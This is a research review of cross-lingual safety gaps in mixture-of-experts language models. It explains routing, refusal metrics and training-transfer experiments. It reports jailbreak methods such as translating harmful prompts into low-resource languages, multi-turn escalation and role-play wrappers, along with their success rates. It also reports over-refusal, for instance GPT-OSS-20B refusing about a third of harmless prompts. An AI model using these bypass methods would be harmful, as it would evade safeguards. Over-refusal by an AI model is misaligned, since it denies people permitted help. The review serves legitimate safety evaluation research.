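# Whether safety training transfers across languages in mixture-of-experts language models

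## How mixture-of-experts models work and what safety training teaches

Before developers release a large language model, they train it to refuse harmful requests. Most of the training examples are in English, and a model that refuses a request in English will sometimes answer the same request in another language. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model processes each piece of text with only a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection depends partly on the language. Safety training in English may therefore leave some of the sub-networks that handle Hindi or Zulu unchanged.

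Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, documented an early case of a model refusing fewer harmful requests in languages other than English. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, in English and in machine translation. GPT-4 refused 99% of the requests in English, 45% in Scots Gaelic and 17% in Zulu. When asked in Scots Gaelic how to build a weapon at home, for example, it gave a numbered list of steps.

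OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-4 is an MoE model or a dense one, in which every token passes through all the parameters of each layer. Translating a harmful prompt has also become a much less effective jailbreak since then. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that sending a translated prompt as a single message was mostly ineffective against several commercial models. But the gap between English and other languages persists in open MoE models. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, report that Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model from Alibaba, complied with 7% of harmful prompts in English and with 28% on average in the Indian languages they tested. The question is whether safety training in English teaches refusal in parts of the model that every language uses.

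### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Non-English scripts usually need more tokens for the same content. As a result, in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a limit of 768 tokens per answer cut off more of the non-English answers than the English ones.

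The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and from there on maintains one running vector per token. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. A layer does this twice. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector at the end of a request can reflect what the earlier words were about. A feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Leaving out some normalisation steps, with h for the vector:

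h ← h + Attention(h and the earlier tokens)

h ← h + FFN(h)

A model's activations are the values in the stream at a given layer and token position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

A refusal is therefore a sequence of ordinary next-token choices, and the first token often determines whether the model refuses. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this to score how likely a model is to refuse. The score is the logarithm of the total probability of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the logarithm of the total probability of all other tokens. Each language needs its own list of opening tokens.

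### One token through an MoE layer

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer leaves attention unchanged but replaces the single feed-forward network with E parallel networks, called experts, and a small router that selects among them. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominant design for large language models, because it lets developers add parameters without a proportional increase in the compute needed to run the model.

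The router is one matrix with a row for each expert. Multiplying a row by h gives that expert's score. In the standard form, which Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out, a softmax then turns the scores into positive weights g_i that add up to 1: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights, runs only those, and outputs

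y = Σ g_i E_i(h), summed over the selected experts.

For example, a toy layer might have four experts, k = 2, and a router with rows (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, −1). It receives a token whose vector is h = (1, 2).

| Expert | Score | Weight after softmax | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.609 | yes |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.224 | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.136 | no |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.030 | no |

If expert 1 outputs (2, −1) for this token and expert 2 outputs (0, 3), then y = 0.609 × (2, −1) + 0.224 × (0, 3), which is about (1.22, 0.06), and the residual stream moves from (1, 2) to (2.22, 2.06). The model doesn't run experts 3 and 4 for this token. The same router would give a token with the vector (2, −1) the scores −1, 2, 1 and 3, so that token would go to experts 4 and 2, and the model wouldn't run expert 1, which had the largest weight for the first token.

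The two weights in the example add up to only 0.833. Many designs rescale the selected weights to sum to 1, which here gives 0.731 and 0.269. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) gets the same weights by applying the softmax only to the selected scores. The layer that Noam Shazeer and colleagues introduced in 2017 also applied the softmax this way, but *Every Expert Matters* (2025) describes its router as adding trainable random noise to the scores before selecting experts.

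Mixtral-8x7B has 8 experts per layer, and the router selects 2. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 and selects 8. Sarvam-30B, an Indian model discussed later because researchers have traced refusal inside it, has 19 layers. The first is dense, and each of the other 18 has 128 experts, from which the router selects 6.

### Shared experts, load balancing and what experts specialise in

Sarvam-30B also has a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of which other experts the router selects. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) gives the usual formula, which adds the shared expert's output, at full weight, to the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B has no shared expert.

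Only part of an MoE model is divided into routed experts. Every token uses the attention parameters, any dense layers and shared experts, and the router, which has to score all the routed experts before selecting a few. All tokens also share the embedding table and the output layer, although each token reads only its own row of the embedding table. Only the routed experts can process one text and be inactive for another, but they hold most of the parameters. According to Lasy and colleagues, sparse MoE models can run with as little as 2–15% of their parameters active per input.

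Without load balancing, training tends to concentrate the work in a handful of experts. An expert that receives more tokens early on improves faster, so the router sends it even more. The common way to balance the load is to add a penalty to the training objective. *Sticky Routing* (2026) calculates this penalty from two quantities per expert: f_i, its share of all selections in the batch, and p_i, its average softmax weight. The penalty is the number of experts times the sum of f_i × p_i. With four experts in equal use, each f and p is 0.25 and the penalty is 1. If two of them split all the selections and weight equally, it is 2. Another method adds a bias to each expert's score and raises it for experts that receive too few tokens. In the Muon paper's layer, this bias affects which experts the router selects but does not directly affect how much their outputs count.

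Each expert in an MoE model handles a mix of loosely related jobs rather than a single specialty such as medicine, Hindi or refusal. Lasy and colleagues tested how specialized experts are in two models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of narrower features, to find the 20 features that best predict when the router selects a given expert. They then sorted features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert covered one coherent subject, its 20 features should fall into a single cluster. They fell into about 11 on average, compared with about 17 under random assignment, so the experts were only somewhat more coherent than chance.

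Load balancing may be one reason that tokens on the same subject are spread across experts, since a batch of text covering few subjects still has to be distributed among all of them. The measurements come from one deep layer in each model and concern only subject matter, so they do not rule out experts that are used more for one language than for others. They do make it unlikely that a search for a single expert devoted to refusal will succeed.

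### What safety training changes

A model fresh from pretraining continues text and has no settled habit of refusing. Safety training supplies the habit, usually in two stages.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. It adjusts the model's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss on each pair, −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t), where x is the request and y_t is the t-th token of the desired answer. If the desired answer opens with "Sorry" and the model gives that token a probability of 5%, the token adds 3.0 to the loss; at 90%, it adds about 0.1. The loss has no separate term for harm, so the model has to learn from the examples which requests to refuse, and in which languages.

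Preference training teaches a model from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model. It uses pairs of answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the model as it was before DPO.

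The harmless examples matter because a model can reduce its loss on harmful requests by refusing nearly everything. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, saw a mild form of this with the dense model Apertus-8B. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused 13.4% of harmless prompts in one multilingual test, up from 10.3%. DPO then lowered the rate to 6.3%.

Safety training can also change an MoE model's routing without correcting many of the experts that produce harmful answers. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, fine-tuned all the parameters of MoE models on refusals and then restored the original routing. The safety gains collapsed, because much of the apparent improvement had come from sending dangerous prompts to experts that already behaved safely. The experts behind the harmful answers were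 still largely uncorrected.

Safety training data are mostly English, partly because pretraining data and the established collections of harmful prompts are too. Neuwinger and colleagues list several obstacles to covering other languages. Native speakers willing to write and check such material are expensive and slow to recruit, and human testers rarely cover smaller languages at scale. Machine translation carries over English names and circumstances, so it misses local extremist groups and slurs. A well-trained model is also likely to refuse to translate harmful prompts for a safety dataset. Evaluation is skewed toward English as well. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, describes current safety methods as developed and validated almost exclusively on English and other high-resource languages.

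### Measuring refusal

The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues measure it with 572 harmful prompts per language. They translate each response back into English and use WildGuard, a moderation model, to label whether it is a refusal. The cross-lingual safety gap is the difference in compliance rate between another language and English on the same prompts. In the figures above, the gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B is 21 percentage points.

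Other studies report the attack success rate, the share of requests for which a judge decides that the model's answer helps with the harmful aim. This is a stricter test, because an answer can fail to refuse and still be useless. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports a compliance rate of 24% and an attack success rate of 16% for the dense model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in Belarusian.

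In languages that a model handles badly, the share of answers that aren't refusals can differ much more from the share that are harmful. Yong and colleagues had people sort GPT-4's answers into harmful, refused and unclear, with the last group including nonsense and misreadings. In Hmong, 29% were harmful, 5% were refusals and 67% were unclear. Counting every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance would put Hmong at 95% and Zulu at 83%, yet Zulu produced nearly twice as many harmful answers. The study's often-quoted 79% is the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of four low-resource languages.

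A model can also score low on either measure by refusing too much, so tests should also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the MoE model GPT-OSS-20B had an attack success rate of 0.4% on translated prompts and refused 32% of harmless ones. The 32% figure is probably too high, since human raters agreed that the supposedly harmless prompts were harmless only 65% of the time. Results also depend on whether the prompt is a direct request or a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a refusal, for instance by putting the request inside a role-play. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation* found that dense models sometimes refused jailbreaks more often in translation, and attributes this to the models following the long role-play less competently.

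A low-resource language is one with little text and few tools available for training models. Many studies classify languages on a scale by Pratik Joshi and colleagues that runs from class 0 (almost no resources) to class 5 (English). The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's class: Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and is in class 2, while Belarusian has 5 million and is in class 3. Yong and colleagues call classes 0 to 2 low-resource, class 3 mid-resource, and classes 4 and 5 high-resource, which makes Hindi high-resource and Belarusian mid-resource. But Kompella and Mahajan treat Hindi as lower-resource than English, and Ivanova counts Belarusian as low-resource. Two studies with conflicting findings on "low-resource languages" may therefore be about different languages.

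### Shared parts or separate parts

If the same parts of a model compute refusal in every language, English training changes parts that a Zulu request also uses. Any remaining gap must then come from how well the request activates those parts. For example, the model may recognise harm only weakly in a language it knows poorly. Wang and colleagues start from a hypothesis of this kind, reasoning that models share much of their internal representation across languages. If each language instead relies on its own parts, English training leaves the parts for other languages largely unchanged, and each of those languages will need its own training examples.

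*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) provides some evidence for separation between languages. It reports that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili retain less than 10% of the English refusal signal in most of the language and model combinations it examined. This is hard to reconcile with refusal working equally well in every language, but it is compatible with a shared mechanism that these four languages barely activate.

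Both possibilities exist in dense models too, since one large feed-forward network can process different languages with different neurons. An MoE model adds a hard boundary, because a routed expert either processes a token or does not. Two languages can still share attention and some of their experts while differing in the rest, and refusal may itself happen in stages. Kompella and Mahajan argue for a mix of shared and separate processing in Sarvam-30B, where the middle layers represent harm in much the same way across languages, but the experts most associated with harmful prompts near the output differ almost entirely between English and the Indian languages.

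## How well safety training in English carries over to other languages

In 2023, Yong and colleagues achieved a 79% success rate in attacks on GPT-4 by trying several low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages, according to the literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Also in 2023, Yue Deng and colleagues published MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, and distinguished deliberate attacks from cases where people get unsafe answers unintentionally.

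Later tests on open models show how much the gap varies between languages. Wang and colleagues translated their 572 harmful prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate and ran them on three dense models. The table gives the compliance rates in percent.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
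| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

In French, Spanish, Italian and Russian, all three models' compliance rates stayed within 3 percentage points of their English rates. Differences that small mean little. Llama complied with 11 prompts in English (1.9%) and 14 in Spanish (2.4%), a difference that chance could easily produce. In Korean it complied with 167 (29.2%), with a sampling error of about 4 points either way, so that gap is real. The gap is far larger in Yoruba, where Gemma complied with 324 prompts, compared with two or three in English.

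The amount of text available in a language predicts these rates only roughly. Llama complied more often in Japanese and Korean than in Thai, even though Thai has less text available than either. The rates also vary by model, and Llama's rate in Korean was almost four times Gemma's.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that set, so Ivanova added three more and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, also a dense model. It complied with 4.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Compliance was higher in languages from lower resource classes, with Bashkir and Tajik in class 1, below Yoruba and Belarusian. The lower rate in Belarusian may also be due to its close relation to Russian, since a model that knows Russian well may understand much of it, but Ivanova did not test this.

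The decline in safety from high-resource to low-resource languages may be more abrupt than gradual. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) sorted 18 languages into four tiers by resources and found a sharp change in safety between the second and third tiers in every model they tested.

### Newer open models and commercial models

Some newer models have almost no gap on direct requests. Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open models with 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, another standard test set, in 60 languages. All the models are dense except GPT-OSS-20B, which is an MoE model. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates in percent, and the last is the share of harmless prompts the model refused.

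| Model | Original English | Translated | Localised | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (MoE) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |

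Neuwinger and colleagues produced the translated prompts by removing the harmful terms from each English request, translating the remaining template, and filling the gaps with new harmful terms. The localised prompts use names and events from the place where people speak the language. The columns therefore differ in content as well as language, and either could explain a difference of a few points.

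Olmo's gap is too large for that caveat to matter much. None of these prompts drew a harmful answer in English, but the translated versions did 13.7% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers more often in English than in translation, both on these prompts and on a second set of 500 prompts in 44 languages. Gemma 4's attack success rate was lower in translation than in English on the first set (4.2% against 6.5%) but higher on the second (3.2% against 0.8%). A single set of prompts can therefore give the wrong sign for a model's gap, at least when the gap is small.

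Qwen3.5-27B had almost no gap between languages and refused only 3.5% of harmless prompts on the first set, so a dense model can refuse consistently across many languages without refusing nearly everything. This does not show that safety training transferred from English, because the model's developers may also have trained it on refusals in other languages. The results also cover only direct requests. Apertus 1.5 8B gave harmful answers to 1.9% of translated requests, but to 24.6% of localised requests to which the researchers had added a jailbreak.

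The gap is 0.4 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 21 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the only two MoE models with figures so far. Routing therefore does not always produce a large gap. But GPT-OSS-20B's gap may be small partly because the model over-refuses, rather than because it recognises harm equally well in every language.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* reports that, in four such languages, single translated prompts mostly failed against commercial models, but conversations that led up to the harmful request over several turns succeeded much more often. Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted these conversations best, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini did worst. DeepSeek-V3 is an open MoE model, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed the architecture of the other two, so the ranking cannot show whether MoE models are more vulnerable. All three models date from 2024, and their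 successors may behave differently.

### Changing the language of the training data

The results above come from finished models, where a safety gap between languages can have many causes. The developer may have trained the model on some German refusals but no Yoruba ones. The model may also have seen so little Yoruba in pretraining that it handles every kind of Yoruba request badly. To isolate the effect of English safety training, researchers need to train copies of one model on safety data in different languages, then compare them in languages not included in that data.

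*Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind on three dense models. The full method trains a model on 802 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, in English and in translation. One ablation, a run that leaves out part of the method, used only the high-resource data, which in this setup means English. Another kept the multilingual data but trained the same number of neurons, chosen at random. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali, Afrikaans, Nepali and Thai, on MultiJail and on AdvBench-x, a translated version of AdvBench.

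| Model and benchmark | Before | English data only | Multilingual data, random neurons | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 30.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 31.5 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 15.6 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 19.9 | 21.7 | 19.5 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 7.8 | 42.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 10.9 | 23.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

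On AdvBench-x, training on English data cut Llama's attack success rate by three quarters, changed Qwen's only slightly, and made Gemma's more than five times as high. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training in English cannot be relied on to carry over to other languages. That could explain Qwen's lack of improvement, but not why training on refusals would make Gemma answer many more harmful requests. Gemma's attack success rate in English was below 1% before training. If it stayed there, the average in the other six languages must have reached about 50%.

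The experiment also changed very little of each model. Zhang and colleagues' method updates only the rows and columns of the attention matrices that matter most for refusing in English, which make up 0.51–0.57% of the parameters. For the English-only run, they mention changing the data but not which parameters were updated. This implies that the run updated the same selection, though they don't say so outright. Ordinary safety training usually adjusts far more of the model, so it might transfer better or worse.

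Repeating this experiment on an MoE model would change only the attention parameters, which all languages share, and leave every expert unchanged. It therefore could not test whether English training misses the experts that other languages use.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Zhang and colleagues' paper, reports a very different result for Gemma. Both teams trained dense models on high-resource data alone, but Gemma 2 9B then had an attack success rate on AdvBench-x of 1.16% in Miao and colleagues' ablation and 42.9% in Zhang and colleagues' study. Gemma's baselines were similar in the two studies (in Bengali, 6.7% and 7.7%), so they do not explain the difference. It may instead come from the parameters each method works on, which are feed-forward neurons for Miao and colleagues and attention for Zhang and colleagues. In Miao and colleagues'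 ablation, Qwen3-8B had a rate of 5.88% on AdvBench-x but 23.39% on MultiJail, so after English training it still failed to refuse many of MultiJail's harmful requests.

The two teams' results for Llama 3.1 8B differ even before any extra training. Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 72.9% in Bengali on AdvBench-x, and Miao and colleagues report 40.1%, though both used GPT-4o as the judge. Because these baselines are more than 30 points apart, comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between the two.

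Zhang and colleagues' tables also appear to contain copying errors. One table lists the same scores, 33.06% on MultiJail and 2.66% on AdvBench-x, for both Gemma and Llama after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. The rise to 42.9% in Gemma may be real, but it needs independent replication before it counts as strong evidence that English safety training does harm in other languages.

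### Transfer from several languages to a new one

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on every language in their set except one, then tested it on the missing language. With Bengali left out, the attack success rate in Bengali was 12.8% on AdvBench-x and 15.2% on MultiJail. Two of the paper's tables give different Bengali baselines. One lists 72.9% for AdvBench-x and 65.7% for MultiJail, and the other swaps them. The Korean baselines are also swapped between the tables. With either set of baselines, the Bengali rate fell by roughly four fifths.

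The other languages followed the same pattern. On MultiJail, attack success fell from 55.9% to 14.0% in Nepali and from 27.3% to 4.1% in Afrikaans when the training data left out the language being tested. Training directly on a language still helped. With Bengali in the data, the Bengali rates were 0.6% on AdvBench-x and 6.0% on MultiJail. This is good evidence that refusal can spread to a language without safety data of its own, but it doesn't show how well English-only training transfers, because each of these models also learned from several other languages.

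Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of the same kind in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. They trained dense models on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested them in those four languages and six others. They mainly propose a new training method, but they also compare it with standard ones, including DPO. These are the attack success rates, in percent, for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on MultiJail in the six languages that were not in the safety data.

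| Language | Before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.5 | 2.9 |
| Vietnamese | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| Korean | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| Thai | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Javanese | 39.4 | 6.7 |
| Swahili | 69.5 | 53.3 |

Transfer worked well in five languages and poorly in Swahili. On a second benchmark, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Swahili rate rose slightly, from 65.2% to 68.2%. Resource level cannot fully explain this, because Qin and colleagues class both Javanese and Swahili as low-resource. Transfer also depends on the model. Qwen3-8B's rate in Javanese rose from 19.7% to 23.2% after DPO and to 35.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

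Safety training can also lower the attack success rate while damaging the rest of the model. Supervised fine-tuning lowered LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's attack success rate to 0.6% in Thai and 6.4% in Javanese, but it also cut the model's average on MMMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, from 48.2% to 17.7%. DPO did less damage, leaving the average at 41.5%. When a model loses as much general ability as it did under supervised fine-tuning, a lower attack success rate is weak evidence that it learned a rule about harm, since it may have become worse at giving any useful answer.

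*CultureGuard* (2025) examined how the number of training languages affects a guard model, a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained versions on 2 to 12 languages and tested them on 20. Performance improved markedly from two training languages to four and only slowly after that, and the final model did about as well on unseen languages as on those in its training data. A chat model must refuse harmful requests as well as recognise them, so even if a few languages are enough for a classifier, a chat model may need more.

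English-only training has worked in some cases, most clearly with Llama in Zhang and colleagues' test and with Gemma in Miao and colleagues'. Neuwinger and colleagues also cite *RefusEU*, a 2026 study by Krasnodebska and colleagues, as finding that English-only refusal training transfers unevenly. The evidence for transfer from several languages is more consistent, though Swahili shows that it can also fail. The training experiments by Zhang, Miao, Qin and their colleagues all started from models that their developers had already safety-trained. They therefore measure the effect of additional training, and the original training may have made transfer easier by teaching some refusal in other languages.

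### What besides missing transfer can produce a gap

A model that barely understands Bashkir might comply with a harmful request because it does not understand the request. It might also understand the request well enough to answer it but fail to recognise that it should refuse. Only in the second case has safety training clearly failed to carry over. Miao and colleagues illustrate this case with a model that answers a factual question correctly in one language and then complies with a harmful request in the same language. A single example cannot show how common this is, and general-knowledge questions may be easier to understand than requests written to get around a refusal.

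Testing harmless and harmful prompts of the same form is a better way to tell whether failures come from poor comprehension or from the refusals. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested nine models that take spoken input, comparing requests in one language with requests that mix two. Mixing languages made the requests harder to understand: on harmless requests, average compliance fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, and the share of off-topic or uncomprehending answers rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Yet the share of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. Poor comprehension alone should have made these answers rarer, because the judge counted an answer as a jailbreak only if it contained harmful content on the topic of the request. Part of the failure must therefore lie in the refusals. The test used speech that mixes languages, and it would be worth repeating with written prompts in Yoruba or Tajik.

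Nonsense answers, already a problem with GPT-4 in Hmong, can also inflate attack success rates. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort answers into safe, unsafe and invalid, and counted both unsafe and invalid answers as successful attacks. After training with one version of their method, Qwen3-8B had an attack success rate of 63.8% in Swahili, of which 57.1 points were invalid answers and only 6.7 were unsafe ones. They report that this problem is specific to Qwen models in Swahili, and that unsafe answers make up most of the rate elsewhere.

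One such language can distort an average. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 21.7% on MultiJail across ten languages, but 94.9% in Swahili. Without Swahili, the average would be 13.5%. Miao and colleagues test Swahili and Zhang and colleagues do not, which is another reason not to compare their averages directly.

Ivanova reports compliance rates of 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the model rarely refused in those languages. Because these figures measure compliance, they are best read as upper limits on the share of harmful answers.

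The review on low-resource languages describes IndicJR, a benchmark by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri that covers 12 Indic languages. In its tests, requiring answers in JSON, a structured data format, raised the number of refusals without preventing jailbreaks. A study that used only such prompts could therefore report a smaller safety gap between English and other languages than users would encounter in ordinary conversation.

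Judging the answers can introduce further errors. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* warns that translating answers back into English before judging them, as Wang and colleagues also do, may distort their meaning. For instance, a translation system might turn broken Yoruba into fluent English, making a useless answer look competent, or lose the wording that marks an answer as a refusal. Qin and colleagues checked a different source of error, the choice of judge, by having GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 judge the answers that GPT-4o had already judged. The ranking of methods was consistent across judges. This supports comparisons between methods, but the ranking can stay the same even if every judge is too strict or too lenient in a particular language.

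Errors in translating the prompts can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. The compliance rate can rise if a translation loses the harmful part of a request, since the model may reasonably answer what is left, and the attack success rate can fall if the translation is too garbled for the model to give a usable answer. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, success rates rose by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu when human translators replaced Google Translate, so the low rates with machine translation had reflected bad translations rather than better safeguards. Ivanova reviewed her Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik translations by hand, but she isn't a native speaker of those languages and relied on her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. She is least confident in the Bashkir translations.

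Wang and colleagues checked their prompts by translating them back into English and scoring how close the results were in meaning to the originals. Yoruba scored 72.4, while the other 10 languages they list scored between 81.6 and 91.4. Translation may therefore explain some of the Yoruba gap, but it is unlikely to explain all 81 points of it in Llama. Translation is less likely to explain the Korean gap, because Korean and Arabic prompts had almost the same score, 84.1 and 85.0, yet Llama complied nearly five times as often in Korean.

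## How the language of the input changes which experts are used

The more experts another language shares with English, the more safety training in English can change the experts that language uses. The amount of sharing varies from layer to layer. Bandarkar and colleagues measured it in four open MoE models by comparing how the router handles the same sentences in English and in 12 other languages. They and the later studies that checked parts of their results used ordinary prose, maths problems and medical questions, not harmful requests.

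### Measuring routing divergence

The sentences come from FLORES-200, a parallel dataset in which each sentence has the same content in every language. A difference in routing between two versions of a sentence therefore comes from the language, not the subject.

At each layer, Bandarkar and colleagues record the router's softmax weights for all E experts, including those the router does not select, and average them over the L tokens of the sentence:

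q = (1/L) Σ p_t

Here p_t is the list of weights for token t. The result, q, adds up to 1 and gives each expert's average share of the routing weight for that sentence. Averaging avoids matching tokens between languages, which is difficult because a translation may have more tokens in a different order. Counting how often the router selects each expert gave noisier distributions than averaging the weights. Using only the last token would also have been less reliable, since routing weights vary a lot with a token's type and part of speech.

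The next step compares the English sentence's q with that of its translation, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure builds on entropy, H(q) = −Σ q_e log₂ q_e, which is 0 when one expert has all the weight and log₂ E when all experts have equal weight. If m is the average of the two distributions, the divergence is

D = H(m) − ½[H(q_English) + H(q_other)]

Identical distributions have a divergence of 0, and distributions with no expert in common have a divergence of 1 bit.

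Suppose a layer has four experts, the English sentence has the distribution (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and its translation has (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). Each sentence uses two experts, and they share the first. Both distributions have an entropy of 1 bit. Their average is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), which has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so D is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits.

Routing becomes more concentrated in later layers, and concentrated distributions can differ more than flat ones. To make layers comparable, Bandarkar and colleagues divide D by an upper limit that depends on the two entropies, log₂ E − ½[H(q_English) + H(q_other)]. In the example the limit is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, so the normalised value is still 0.5. If each language instead spreads its weight equally over three experts, two of which are shared, D falls to 0.33 bits but the limit falls to 0.42 bits, so the normalised value rises to 0.80. A language's routing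 divergence at a layer is this normalised value averaged over all the sentences.

### Divergence at different depths

Routing divergence from English tends to be high in the first layers, low in the middle and high again in the last layers. This U-shape is clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but two of the four models have notable exceptions.

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Divergence from English |
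|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | Clear U-shape |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | Clear U-shape, higher at the start than at the end |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 32 | 16 | 2 | U-shape only if the first two layers are left out |
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 8 | U-shape in French and Chinese, but not in most languages |

A plausible reason for the U-shape is that early layers process a language's script and word forms, late layers produce words in it, and middle layers work mostly on meaning. Research on dense models had already found that languages share representations in the middle layers. Sharing is incomplete even there, since related languages such as Bengali and Assamese still have more similar routing than unrelated ones do.

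In Phi-3.5-MoE, the first layer sends tokens of every language to the same few experts. Bandarkar and colleagues could not explain this, though they suggest poor load balancing as a possible cause. In OLMoE, some languages do not show the U-shape. They attribute this to the model's weak performance in languages other than English, since French and Chinese, which it handles reasonably well, do show it.

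A later experiment casts some doubt on that explanation. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) continued OLMoE's pretraining on 35 billion tokens of English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian. The model became much better at predicting text in the six non-English languages and at judging its grammar. But divergence between languages was still lowest in the first layer and rose unevenly towards the last.

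Part of the disagreement may come from how divergence was measured. Khandelwal and colleagues did not normalise by entropy or use parallel texts. Normalising raises the values for early layers relative to late ones, because it divides by a smaller number where routing is flatter. It could therefore produce some of the early divergence in the U-shape, but it cannot produce the late rise.

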